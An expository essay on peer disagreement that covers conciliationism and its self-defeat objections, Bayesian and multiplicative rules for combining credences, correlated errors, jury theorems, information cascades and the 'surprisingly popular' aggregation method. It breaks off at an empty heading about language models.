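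A stronger objection is that Ann has no right to count Beth's other opinions against her. Beth disagrees about those too, so Ann should treat the whole group of questions as one large dispute and set aside her reasoning about all of it. Elga replies that setting aside so much of Ann's outlook would leave no fact about how reliable she considers Beth. Ann might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but Ann's moral and political views help to settle how far skill in mathematics predicts good moral judgement. The equal weight view therefore has no definite implication for the larger dispute.

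That reply means the equal weight view doesn't require universal doubt, but it doesn't justify Ann in carrying on as before. If the view implies nothing about the larger dispute, it hasn't shown that her opinions about souls and rights are well founded, and she is using those opinions to discount Beth. Beth can discount Ann in the same way. Elga also applies his rule to a person's own past opinions, so someone who has just had a spiritual revelation or lost their faith should severely discount what they used to think. A recent convert to a cult could follow that advice perfectly and dismiss every doubt they once had.

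Christensen also doubts that Ann would be left with no opinion of Beth's reliability. She would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, which might support some estimate of it. Elga himself says Ann might have to give Beth's view significant weight if they agreed about much of politics and differed only over abortion and a few closely related questions.

So Elga's answer still allows some dogmatism, because people who disagree about more questions may trust each other less on every one of them. Ann can limit this effect by considering the questions separately. For example, she and Beth can look for evidence they both accept about the age at which humans begin to feel pain, which is one of the questions connected with abortion. If Beth turns out to be right about several such questions, Ann has less reason to assume that Beth is wrong about the rest.

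### Extreme views and conflicting basic principles

Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who tells you that nearly everyone is deluded. He says he saw Elvis in his waffle, and Elvis told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. You can't dismiss him as you dismissed the stranger with the almanac, because that argument required you to be sure that you are reliable, and he denies that you are. If you set aside everything he disputes, you have almost nothing left to judge either of you by.

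Under one possible rule, you should move towards a dissenter unless you have independent grounds for thinking you are better placed to judge. The man in the hat should then shake nearly all your beliefs, since he disputes any grounds you could offer. Christensen prefers moving to the extent that you have independent grounds for thinking the dissenter is as well informed as you and as likely to have reasoned correctly. You have years of such evidence about your friend at the restaurant and almost none about the man in the hat.

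Under this second rule, you can be humble without reopening every question that somebody disputes. You could be mistaken about almost anything, but that isn't evidence that you are mistaken about a particular question, and neither is the word of someone you have no reason to trust. The rule also fits the case of Ann and Beth better than Elga's reply does. As two people disagree about more, they have fewer shared beliefs by which to judge each other, so the pressure to change their views weakens gradually.

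The man in the hat can follow the same rule and ignore you. That doesn't make his beliefs reasonable, because the rule only covers how much weight to give other people's opinions, and he is also ignoring a lot of ordinary evidence about Elvis and waffles.

Less eccentric people can also lack common ground. In a deep disagreement, one person may treat scripture as evidence about the age of the Earth while another relies only on rocks and radioactive decay. Barker suggests in *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement* that discovering any disagreement gives you evidence about the practices behind your belief, and that how you should respond depends on whether you have some kind of trust in those practices to fall back on. Christensen's rule would give either side in the dispute about the Earth's age little reason to revise its belief. Neither side should take this as support for its methods, since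 it follows only from how little they share.

The rule is less helpful when you know the extremist and have good reason to trust them. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, adapts Kelly's case of a Holocaust denier. Rory, who works at a magazine, mentions an article she has read about the 14th-century plague. Max, an editor whom she considers her peer on common historical knowledge, replies that the plague never happened. He isn't drunk or tired. Rory clearly shouldn't start to doubt that the plague happened, but what entitles her to dismiss Max?

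Christensen would say that a sincere and informed denial is so unusual that Max is probably joking, or has lost a bet. Justin thinks Rory may also use some of her evidence about the plague. She can't appeal to common historical knowledge, because she rated Max as her equal on that, but the article told her more than most people know. Justin admits that his view leaves open what she should do if Max has read the same article. That is a serious gap, because she would be just as right to dismiss him then. Christensen's explanation covers that case too, since having read the article would make Max's sincere denial even stranger.

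### When peers dispute conciliationism

Conciliationism is itself a controversial view, and some philosophers argue that it therefore undermines itself. Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, states the argument in three steps:

1. If people who recognise each other as peers find that they disagree about a claim, they should suspend belief in it. (This is a simple form of conciliationism.)
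2. Philosophers who recognise each other as peers disagree about conciliationism.
3. So they should suspend belief in conciliationism.

If the argument succeeds, nobody who knows about the dispute can reasonably believe conciliationism, however convincing the restaurant case seems, though the argument doesn't show that conciliationism is false. Christensen told 3:16 that he is significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but he suspects he is still a bit more confident than conciliationism permits.

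Elga found a further problem with conciliationism, which Gausselin (2024) explains in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem* using Elga's own example. Suppose one consumer magazine recommends buying only toaster X, but also tells its readers to follow a rival magazine, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody can take all of the first magazine's advice. A conciliationist can end up in the same position. When a peer disagrees with you about some ordinary question, conciliationism requires you to move towards the peer's view. If enough other peers favour a steadfast view of disagreement, it also requires you to adopt that view, which may require you not to move. These requirements conflict if you shouldn't hold a belief that you think you ought not to hold.

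Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, concludes that you should conciliate about every topic except disagreement itself. He defends this apparent special pleading by arguing that any fundamental method of weighing evidence needs the same exemption, because a method that recommended a conflicting rival would give inconsistent advice. That may be a good reason to want the exemption, but it gives you no reason to think you have judged this topic well. The case for conciliating was that you might have made a mistake without noticing, which could easily happen when you think about disagreement.

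Gausselin argues that exempting conciliationism from its own advice wouldn't remove the conflict. Suppose Tom has moved towards Jimmy's opinion on a philosophical question because he considers Jimmy a peer. Jimmy then tells him, "I'm not your intellectual equal." If Tom's credence that they are peers is 0.9 and Jimmy's is 0.1, Tom should split the difference at 0.5. But then he no longer believes that Jimmy is his peer, so he seems to have lost his reason for moving on the original question. Because this disagreement is about Jimmy, an exemption for theories of disagreement doesn't apply.

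Dixon thinks the problem is almost certainly permanent. Any defence of conciliationism must rely on premises that philosophers will dispute, and a conciliationist should then suspend belief in those premises too. For example, several philosophers, including fellow conciliationists, have rejected Elga's argument for his exemption. Dixon says the same about attempts to live with the problem. Will Fleisher, for instance, suggests that philosophers can endorse conciliationism without believing it, as a scientist may pursue and defend an unconfirmed theory, but others dispute that this is the right attitude. Philosophers rarely agree about such things, so Dixon expects that conciliationists will never be justified in believing their view, and he concludes that everyone should disbelieve it.

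The last step is the weakest. If peers are divided over conciliationism, a conciliationist should suspend belief in it, and disbelieving it would ignore the peers who accept it. To get from suspending belief to disbelief, Dixon relies on the principle that you should disbelieve a theory if you are justified in thinking that it will almost certainly never be justified. Philosophers can dispute that principle too, and a conciliationist would then have to suspend belief in it. Someone who rejects conciliationism needn't accept that disagreement about a view makes it unjustified.

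To defend conciliationism, Justin first divides it into four claims: a definition of peers, the independence principle, the rule of equal weight, and the claim that evidence about your reliability (higher-order evidence) should change your belief about the question itself. Only the last claim takes you from "I may have got this wrong" to "I should be less sure", and it isn't specific to disagreement. It also implies that Aisha, the pilot at risk of hypoxia, should doubt her fuel calculation. Justin argues that if higher-order evidence should affect our beliefs at all, conciliationism probably follows, and that the charge of self-defeat depends on how much effect such evidence should have.

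Dixon's argument assumes that disagreement always requires you to suspend belief. Justin points out that someone who works with credences can instead average them, perhaps giving some people's more weight. If eight peers had a credence of 0.8 in conciliationism and two had 0.1, the plain average would be 0.66, so applying conciliationism to itself would still leave it more likely true than not. Dixon anticipates this kind of reply and says that such favourable cases are probably rare.

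Justin shows that conciliationism needn't undermine itself, but whether it does so now depends on what philosophers think of it. Gausselin quotes Christensen's 2009 remark that opinion on the view was divided roughly evenly. If that is still true, a conciliationist who averages these opinions will have a credence near one half in the view.

Denying that higher-order evidence should affect our beliefs would avoid the problem, but it would also allow Aisha to remain as confident as ever that she had enough fuel, despite knowing about the risk of hypoxia. A policy for handling self-doubt could also apply to itself without any disagreement. If you had taken a drug that might impair your reasoning about how to respond to such drugs, you would have reason to doubt whatever policy you settled on, including the policy of doubting yourself.

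## Calculating how far another opinion should move you

When you have no good reason to discount a dissenter, you still have to decide how far to move. Suppose you are a doctor who thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has a particular infection, and a colleague puts it at 80%. Depending on how she arrived at her figure, you might be right to stay at 30%, move part of the way, adopt her figure, or become more confident than she is.

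### Her credence as an observation

Ruth treated Clara's answer about the piano as an observation and multiplied her own odds by its likelihood ratio. You can do the same with a number. If your colleague reports a credence of q, then

new odds = your odds × (probability that she reports q if the claim is true ÷ probability that she reports q if it is false)

As Mulligan points out in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, you therefore need to estimate how likely she was to say this if the patient has the infection, and how likely if not. Suppose you know from past cases that she says "0.8" for about 20% of infected patients and 5% of uninfected ones. The ratio is 4, so your odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, which is a credence of about 0.63. You don't need to adjust separately for her competence, because the two percentages already reflect it.

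The percentages must also reflect what you already know. If you have both seen the same blood test, her record with patients in general will exaggerate how much you learn from her. You need to know how often she says "0.8" about infected and uninfected patients whose blood tests look like this one.

To prepare for any answer she might give, you need a pair of percentages for every figure she could name. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) calculates how fast the work grows. With two claims and one other person whose credences come in steps of 0.25, you need opinions about 140 combinations of facts and reports. With two other people and steps of 0.1, you need more than 300,000. You also probably have no settled opinion about what someone you have only just met would say in each case. People look for shortcuts for both reasons.

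### Deferring to an expert or a guru

The calculation is easy if your colleague knows everything you know and more, and you trust her judgement completely. Elga calls such a person an expert. If P stands for your probabilities and P′ for hers, you treat her as an expert about a claim H when

P(H | her probabilities are P′) = P′(H)

The vertical bar means "given that". If you learn that her probability is 0.8, you adopt 0.8, whatever you thought before, because she has already taken your reasons into account.

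If you trust her judgement but have some information X that she lacks, you should treat her as what Elga calls a guru:

P(H | her probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

In Elga's example of the secret cloud-seeder, X is the fact that somebody has been seeding the clouds. If the forecaster assigns a 40% probability to rain given X, the seeder should adopt 40%.

Elga uses the same distinction for your own future opinions. According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, you should treat your future self as an expert. But if you had sushi for breakfast and expect to forget it within a year, you shouldn't doubt it now. You can still treat your future self as a guru, since your future self would be confident about the sushi given the memories you have today.

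### Averaging and multiplying

Often each person has information that the other lacks, and neither can describe all of it. You may then have little to use besides the two credences. Linear averaging adds them and divides by two, so credences of 0.3 and 0.8 give 0.55. You can also give one credence more weight than the other.

Easwaran and colleagues defend a rule that multiplies instead. They call it Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If your credence is p and hers is q, then

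new credence = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

For 0.3 and 0.8 this is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. The rule is simpler in odds, where you multiply yours by hers to get 3/7 × 4 = 12/7. You got the same answer from your colleague's record because the likelihood ratio there happened to equal her odds. Upco agrees with the full Bayesian calculation whenever the two are equal, which requires her to be four times as likely to say "0.8" if the claim is true as if it is false, nine times as likely to say "0.9", and so on.

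A third rule, geometric pooling, takes the square root of each product before rescaling, and gives about 0.57.

All three rules give the same result if the two people swap credences, so any of them could count as giving equal weight. They differ most when people nearly agree. In an example from Christensen, a doctor is 0.97 confident of a drug dosage after allowing for possible mistakes, and an equally good colleague who worked it out independently is 0.96 confident. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident, even though the colleague has just confirmed the answer. Upco gives 0.998, because two doctors are very unlikely to make mistakes that lead to the same dosage. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy, and no average can produce it.

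When you average your credence with a colleague's, her report of 0.8 raises yours if you are at 0.3, leaves it unchanged if you are at 0.8, and lowers it if you are at 0.97. That makes sense if she has seen everything you have seen, but not if she has run a separate test that came out positive.

### Removing a shared starting point

Upco multiplies two complete opinions, including what both people believed before they saw any evidence. Suppose you and your colleague both know that one in ten patients like this one has the infection, so you each began at 0.1. You then ran different tests with independent results, meaning that if you knew whether the patient was infected, knowing one result wouldn't help you predict the other.

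Your test moved your credence from 0.1 to 0.3. That is a move in odds from 1/9 to 3/7, which multiplied your odds by about 3.9. Her test moved her odds from 1/9 to 4, multiplying them by 36. Anyone who knew both results would start at 1/9 and multiply by both factors, reaching odds of about 15.4 to 1, or a credence of about 0.94.

Upco gave only 0.63 because it counted the low starting point twice, once in your opinion and once in hers. To correct this, divide it out once:

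new odds = your odds × her odds ÷ odds at the shared starting point

Your colleague should therefore go from 0.8 to 0.94 after hearing your estimate of 0.3, even though you seem to disagree with her and averaging would make her less confident. You rose from 0.1 to 0.3 because you found evidence for the infection that she didn't have. If you had both started at 0.5, your drop to 0.3 would mean you had found evidence against it, and she should come down to 0.63. She needs to know where you started to tell which way to move.

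The same two numbers can therefore call for very different responses from you:

| How your colleague reached 0.8 | Her report multiplies your odds by | Your credence moves from 0.3 to |
|---|---|---|
| From information you have already taken into account | 1 | 0.30 |
| From a separate test, starting at 0.5 | 4 | 0.63 |
| From your test result as well as her own | 9.3 | 0.80 |
| From a separate test, starting at the 0.1 you shared | 36 | 0.94 |

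Easwaran and colleagues describe such adjustments using a break-even point, the credence at which the other person's report would give you no reason to move. You divide their odds by the odds at that point. The break-even point is 0.5 for plain Upco, the prior when you share one, and your own current credence when the other person is an expert.

### Why averaging depends on the order

Suppose you give a claim a probability of 0.3 and then meet two peers, one at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. If you average your opinion with each peer's as you meet them, you end at 0.6 when you meet the one at 0.5 first, and at 0.525 when you meet the one at 0.8 first. Averaging all three at once gives 0.533. Cohen suggests keeping a running average of everyone you have met, so that the order makes no difference. Easwaran and colleagues object that you would then have to remember how many people had contributed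 to each of your opinions.

A running average also doesn't help when you receive other kinds of evidence. In *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, Wilson (2009) imagines two peers who know that a coin is either fair or certain to land heads. One has a credence of 0.8 that it is biased, and the other has 0.2. They see it land heads once, which doubles each peer's odds that it is biased.

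- If they average first, they meet at 0.5, and the toss then takes them to 0.667.
- If they see the toss first, they go to 0.889 and 0.333, and the average of those is 0.611.

The peers have the same information either way, so the order in which they learn it seemingly shouldn't matter. Wilson compares the problem to a $100 tree with two discounts, $5 off and 20% off, which costs $75 or $76 depending on which is applied first. The shop can choose the higher price, but the peers have no similar reason to prefer one order. If they learn both pieces of information at the same moment, the averaging rule gives them no definite answer.

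The order of multiplication doesn't matter, but the toss must count only once. If Wilson's peers multiply their odds first, they get even odds, and the toss takes them to a probability of 0.667. If both have already updated on the toss, their odds are 8 to 1 and 1 to 2, which multiply to 4 to 1, or 0.8. Dividing by 2 removes the second copy of the toss and brings them back to 0.667.

Averaging can also make unrelated questions look related. Suppose your credence is one third that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay and one third that Brazil will win the next World Cup. Your friend's credence is two thirds for each, and you both think the questions are unrelated. If you average your credences in the four combinations of answers, you get one half for each question. But if Brazil then wins, your credence in Montevideo rises to five ninths. Averaging amounts to assuming that one of you must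 be right about everything, so Brazil's win, which your friend thought more likely than you did, also counts as evidence for their view on Montevideo. If you apply Upco to the four combinations instead, the questions stay unrelated.

*What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) gives an example in which averaging two people's credences reverses a judgment they share. Learning claim A would lower one person's credence in claim B from 0.4 to 0.33 and the other's from 0.7 to 0.69, so both regard A as evidence against B. After they average their credences, learning A would raise their shared credence in B from 0.55 to 0.59.

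*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) contains the strongest result in favour of multiplying. Pettigrew and Weisberg suppose that you read two newspaper columns about different candidates, revise your credence about each candidate in turn, and adjust your related opinions to fit. They prove that Upco, which multiplies credences, is the only rule with four plausible properties that always gives the same final opinions whichever column you read first. One property is that the rule treats you and the columnist symmetrically, which you wouldn't want if the columnist were better informed than you. Another is that two people who are both at 0.5 should stay there. Sometimes the order ought to matter, too, since a pundit might give you a wild answer out of anger that you consulted a rival first.

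### Adding the other person's evidence to yours

Suppose you and a friend have a coin of unknown bias, and each of you starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely. You toss it 20 times in private and get 5 heads. Your friend does the same and gets 15. You think it probably lands heads about a quarter of the time, and your friend thinks about three quarters. If the two of you average your credences in each possible bias, you conclude that the coin is probably strongly biased one way or the other. But if you had told each other your results, you would both know that 40 tosses gave 20 heads, and your best guess would be that the coin is fair.

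Multiplying the two credences gives the same answer as sharing the results. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain why, building on a more general theorem that Franz Dietrich published in 2010. Your present credence in each bias is proportional to your starting credence multiplied by the probability of your results given that bias, and the same is true of your friend's. The product of the two credences therefore takes both sets of results into account, as if you had seen all 40 tosses yourself, and you don't need to know what your friend saw to calculate it.

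This works under three conditions. Each hypothesis must determine how probable the evidence was, as a coin's bias determines the probability of heads. The two bodies of evidence must be independent, assuming any given hypothesis is true. And unless your friend started by treating the hypotheses as equally likely, you must know their starting credences so that you can divide them out. Those credences need not have been sensible.

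If you multiply without knowing your friend's initial hunch, you treat that hunch as though it were further evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this can be reasonable if you respect your friend's judgement, because the hunch may reflect insight you lack. It is a mistake if you think the hunch is worthless.

Geometric pooling is more cautious than Upco with the same information. Suppose you saw 70 heads in 100 tosses and your friend saw 30 in a different 100. Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Geometric Pooling* that pooling your opinions this way gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Upco gives the equivalent of 100 heads in 200 tosses, which is what the two of you actually saw.

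Multiplying can also help when you consult two experts. Suppose you would adopt either expert's credence if you heard it alone, and you plan to average the two if you hear both. Pettigrew and Weisberg cite a 1995 proof that this plan is coherent only if you are certain the experts will never differ. If the first expert says 0.8, you move to 0.8. You also plan to end up halfway between 0.8 and the second expert's credence, so you must expect that credence to be 0.8 on average. The same must hold with the experts reversed, and two varying quantities can each be the best prediction of the other only if they are always equal.

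If two experts started from your credence and gathered independent evidence, you can multiply their odds together and divide by yours. If you started at 0.7 and each expert reports 0.8, you should move to about 0.87, because each has found evidence that the other hasn't.

Averaging suits some questions. Suppose you saw 60 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and your friend saw 80 in another 100. Your credences that the next toss will land heads will be close to 0.6 and 0.8. Together you saw 140 heads in 200 tosses, so the right credence is about 0.7, the average of the two. Applying Upco to the two predictions would give about 0.86. All your evidence about the next toss is evidence about the coin's bias, so you should multiply your credences about the bias and then work out the prediction.

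### Where multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying credences overstates the evidence when people share it. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, three friends in Southern California are planning a day at the beach. It is sunny there 80% of the time and none of them has seen a forecast, so each has a credence of 0.8 that Saturday will be sunny. Plain Upco would raise their credences to 0.985, although nobody has learned anything. Setting the break-even point at 0.8 keeps their credences at 0.8.

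That correction is easy because they all know what they share, but usually you don't know what you share with someone else. If one opinion poll makes you 70% confident that a party will win, and someone else is 80% confident, you should adopt 80% if they saw your poll and some others, but go above 80% if they saw only different polls. The calculation is harder still when several people may have relied on the same source. If you can ask only one question about someone's opinion, "What have you seen that I haven't?" is a good choice.

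People who share all their evidence can still make independent mistakes in reading it. The friends at the restaurant saw the same bill, but a slip by one doesn't make a slip by the other more likely, so Easwaran and colleagues think Upco is suitable there. They treat less conclusive evidence differently. Suppose two meteorologists study the same data, and each knows that it supports a probability of rain of either 0.6 or 0.4. Each is 75% confident that the right reading is 0.6, which gives a credence in rain of 0.55. When they compare notes, they should multiply their odds that 0.6 is the right reading, which makes them 90% confident of it and raises their credence in rain to 0.58. However many colleagues agree with them, that credence should never go above 0.6, because agreement about what the data support adds nothing to the data. If they multiplied their odds of rain directly, a third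 colleague at 0.55 would be enough to take them past 0.6.

Upco can also mislead you if the other person is poorly calibrated, meaning that things they call 80% likely don't happen 80% of the time. The figure of 0.94 for the infected patient depends on your colleague's 0.8 being well calibrated. Suppose instead that she has the record described at the start, and says "0.8" about 20% of infected patients and 5% of uninfected ones. If one patient in ten is infected, only about 31% of the patients she says this about have the infection. Her report should then multiply your odds by 4 rather than 36, which moves you to 0.63. When you have someone's record, using it is safer than reasoning from where they must have started.

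Without a record, you can make rougher corrections. If a basketball fan is always too hopeful about their team, you might set their break-even point at 0.6 and treat "0.6" as no news and "0.5" as a bad sign. If someone's credences are too extreme in both directions, you can move their odds closer to even, for instance by taking the square root. The average of several people's forecasts tends to need the opposite correction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* cites theoretical and empirical work showing that this average is not confident enough, and that moving it towards 0 or 1 can make it considerably more accurate. Forecasters usually choose the size of that adjustment based on what would have worked best on past questions.

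A peer who reports 0.5 has no effect under Upco. That is right if they know nothing about the question. But if you both began at 0.1, they have found evidence that multiplied their odds by 9. If you are now at 0.3, that evidence should move you to about 0.79. A peer may also report 0.5 because they studied the same evidence as you and found it inconclusive. If you are at 0.9, that gives you some reason to think you have read too much into the evidence, and Upco would wrongly leave you at 0.9.

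A reported credence of 0.5 can be very informative when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you she has a credence of 0.5 in 8 April and 0.5 in 9 April. If you apply Upco only to the question "Is it 8 April?", your credence stays at 1 in 365, as if she had told you nothing. You have to apply Upco to all the dates in the year, multiplying your credence in each by Alice's, which correctly gives you 0.5 for each of the two days.

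But a longer list of possibilities isn't always better. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a walk with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. You see a distant tree that could be a beech, an elm, a fir or a spruce, and your credence in spruce is 0.2. Putnam probably can't tell firs from spruces either, but he happens to give 0.3 to fir and 0.1 to spruce. If you multiplied your credences by his for all four species, your credence in spruce would fall to about 0.08. He can presumably recognise a conifer, though, so you should combine your opinions only on whether the tree is one and rely on your own judgement about the species, which gives spruce about 0.15.

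## Counting dissenters who share sources or errors

Suppose a hundred of Ruth's relatives tell her that the piano was in the den. Only two of them, both aunts, ever visited the house, and the other 98 are repeating what the aunts told them. Ruth again starts with a credence of 0.8 in the living room, and each aunt names the right room four times in five. If the aunts remember independently, each aunt's report divides Ruth's odds on the living room by 4. Her odds fall from 4:1 to 1:4, and her credence falls to 0.2.

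The other 98 relatives should not change Ruth's odds any further. Once she knows what the aunts said, she would expect the rest to say "the den" wherever the piano was, so their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1. If she treated all hundred relatives as independent witnesses, she would divide her odds by 4 a hundred times and become more certain of the den than of almost anything else she believes. A cousin who had compared the aunts' story with an old photograph would count as separate evidence.

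### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting large numbers is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, under two conditions:

- Competence: every member has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
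- Independence: whether some members are right tells you nothing about whether others are.

The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the correct answer 60% of the time. Over many tosses, the share of correct ones settles near 60%, so the majority is very likely to be right.

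Each of these votes has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Opposing votes cancel, so only the size of the lead matters. A 60–40 vote multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A lead of 20 among a million voters would have the same effect, which suggests how strong the independence assumption is.

A secret ballot doesn't make jurors' votes independent. Even if the jurors never speak to each other, they have heard the same witnesses and sat in the same hot courtroom, and they may have grown up with the same assumptions. If one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

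The theorem's independence condition may hold once you take into account everything the jurors share, but its competence condition then becomes implausible, because some of what they share will be misleading. Suppose that in nine trials out of ten the evidence is sound and each juror is right 70% of the time, while in the tenth a convincing witness lies and each juror is right only 30% of the time. The average juror is right 66% of the time. A huge jury gets nearly every sound trial right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it can never do better than 90%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a revised theorem for situations like this, in which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

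### The effective number of opinions

Leslie Kish's 1965 book *Survey Sampling* is the usual source for a formula that measures how much a group loses when its members make the same mistakes. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each person's estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. When every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average rises to v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent people whose average would have that same variance.

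If nine judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, their effective number is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4) = 9/4.2, or about 2.1 independent judges. For a hundred people with a correlation of 0.5, it is just under 2. Adding people helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, even a million judges would count as only about 2.5 independent ones.

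Small correlations matter in large groups. In the example of the lying witness, the jurors' errors have a correlation of only about 0.06, yet that limits any jury to the value of about 16 independent jurors. (A majority of 15 independent jurors, each right 66% of the time, would indeed be right about 90% of the time.)

The correlation in the formula is between people's errors, and you can't infer it from how often they agree. Two people who are nearly always right will nearly always agree, even if their rare mistakes are unrelated. To measure the correlation, you need questions whose answers you know. The formula also works best when all pairs are about equally correlated. If half the dissenters got their opinion from one newspaper and half from another, it is simpler to count the newspapers.

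### Information cascades

Ruth's relatives were only repeating what they had heard. People who have their own evidence and reason well can also add nothing to what others know. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains how this happens, using the case of people who face the same choice one after another and see what earlier people chose but not why.

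Suppose surgeons decide one after another whether to adopt a new operation, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each has private evidence, perhaps from a few patients, that favors the better operation 70% of the time.

1. Ann goes first and follows her evidence. If she adopts the operation, everyone can tell that her evidence was favourable.
2. Bob sees that Ann adopted. If his evidence is favourable too, he also adopts. If it is unfavourable, the two pieces of evidence cancel, and the model assumes that he then follows his own. Either way, his choice reveals his evidence.
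3. Carol sees that both adopted. Even if her own evidence is unfavourable, it is two against one, so she adopts.
4. Dan knows that Carol would have adopted whatever her evidence was, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and he adopts too. So does everyone after him.

Carol is in an information cascade, meaning her best choice is the same whatever her private evidence shows. A thousand surgeons may eventually perform the operation based on what Ann and Bob saw. If Ann and Bob had made opposite choices, their evidence would have cancelled out and Carol would have had only her own to go on, but eventually two consecutive surgeons in Ann and Bob's position will agree. Even when the private evidence is barely better than a guess, the chance that no cascade has begun by the twentieth surgeon is under 0.1%.

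With evidence that is right 70% of the time, the cascade is correct about 84% of the time. In the other 16%, everyone makes the same mistake, although the surgeons together have enough evidence to be almost certain of the truth. The outcome also depends on the order of the evidence, since two favourable results followed by two unfavourable ones lead everybody to adopt, while the reverse order leads everybody to refuse.

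Carol is right to follow Ann and Bob, since the operation is still 70% likely to be better after she allows for her own unfavourable evidence. But while her choice helps her own patients, it gives the next surgeon no new information.

Cascades are easy to break for the same reason. If a journal published one unfavourable result as reliable as a single surgeon's evidence, it would cancel half of what the cascade rests on, and the next surgeon with unfavourable evidence would refuse. Nobody in the model with ordinary evidence would go against an established cascade. A surgeon who does refuse may therefore have better evidence than the rest, and her colleagues could learn more by asking her why than by counting another adopter. (She may also just be stubborn, which the model doesn't allow for.)

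Cascades depend on choices that hide information. If each surgeon announced a probability instead of a yes or no, Carol's figure would be lower when her evidence was unfavourable, so Dan could work out what she had seen. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when choices respond to every small difference in belief, people eventually learn the truth. Adding a few options doesn't always prevent a cascade, and a tempting middle option can even start one sooner. Economists have tested the theory on people in laboratories, where they can control each person's private evidence.

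### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Often you can't find out who copied whom. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose correcting for shared information by asking each person one extra question. Their main example is "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who say no probably know that. The majority all rely on the same fact, so a vote counts it once for each of them.

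The method has three steps:

1. Ask everyone for their answer.
2. Ask everyone what percentage of the others will say yes.
3. Choose the answer that is more common than people predicted, which Prelec and colleagues call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

Suppose that 90% of people would call Philadelphia the capital if it were, and 60% would if it were not. Everyone knows these two figures but not which situation they are in. Most people call it the capital in both situations, so you can't tell from the majority answer which one is real.

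Suppose also that everyone initially thought the two situations equally likely. People who say yes then think there is a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict that 78% will say yes. People who say no think the chance is 20%, so they predict 66%. In reality, 60% say yes, so the average prediction for yes is about 73%. That is too high, which means "no" is more popular than expected.

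In the actual survey, those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The two groups were about equally confident, so giving more weight to confident people would not have changed the result. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can always work. They construct two questions, one whose right answer is yes and one whose right answer is no. Two thirds of people say yes to each, with exactly the same levels of confidence, and only their predictions of how others will answer differ.

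They tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted fairly even splits, which gave the method little information. On the 290 questions with recorded confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

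Shared information can make a panel's majority less accurate than its average member, as happened with the art prices. Most people know that few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so they guess low when they are unsure. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of a professional panel did so only 10% of the time. "Above $30,000" became the surprisingly popular answer once about a quarter of the panel voted for it.

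The method's guarantee assumes a large group of people who answer honestly and know how opinion would divide in each possible situation. People who can't predict others' answers do little harm, because a guess of 50% moves the result towards the majority's answer. Systematic mistakes in predicting others' answers are more serious. Suppose 6% of people say that the moon landings were faked, and people predict on average that 4% will say so. The method would then choose "faked", because it can't distinguish a minority with special knowledge from one that is merely larger than people realise. It also can't find an answer that nobody has evidence for. Anyone who wants an answer to win can cheat by predicting that few people will choose it, though Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people under a scoring rule that rewards honesty.

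Several later studies have found the method useful for other kinds of questions. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends it to rankings. Four countries can be ranked by population in 24 ways, and few people could predict what share of others would choose each one. The researchers therefore asked participants to predict only the most common top choice or ranking, then applied the method to each pair of countries.

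They tested this with 720 online participants, who ranked countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. People's own answers were about as bad as random guesses at picking the top item, and so were their predictions of others' choices, but combining the two gave much better results. With full rankings for both, the method beat six standard voting rules that had three times as many votes. The researchers needed some questions with known answers to choose two numerical settings. The original method doesn't need any, so it also suits questions about history or policy whose answers nobody can check.

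### Shared mistakes among language models

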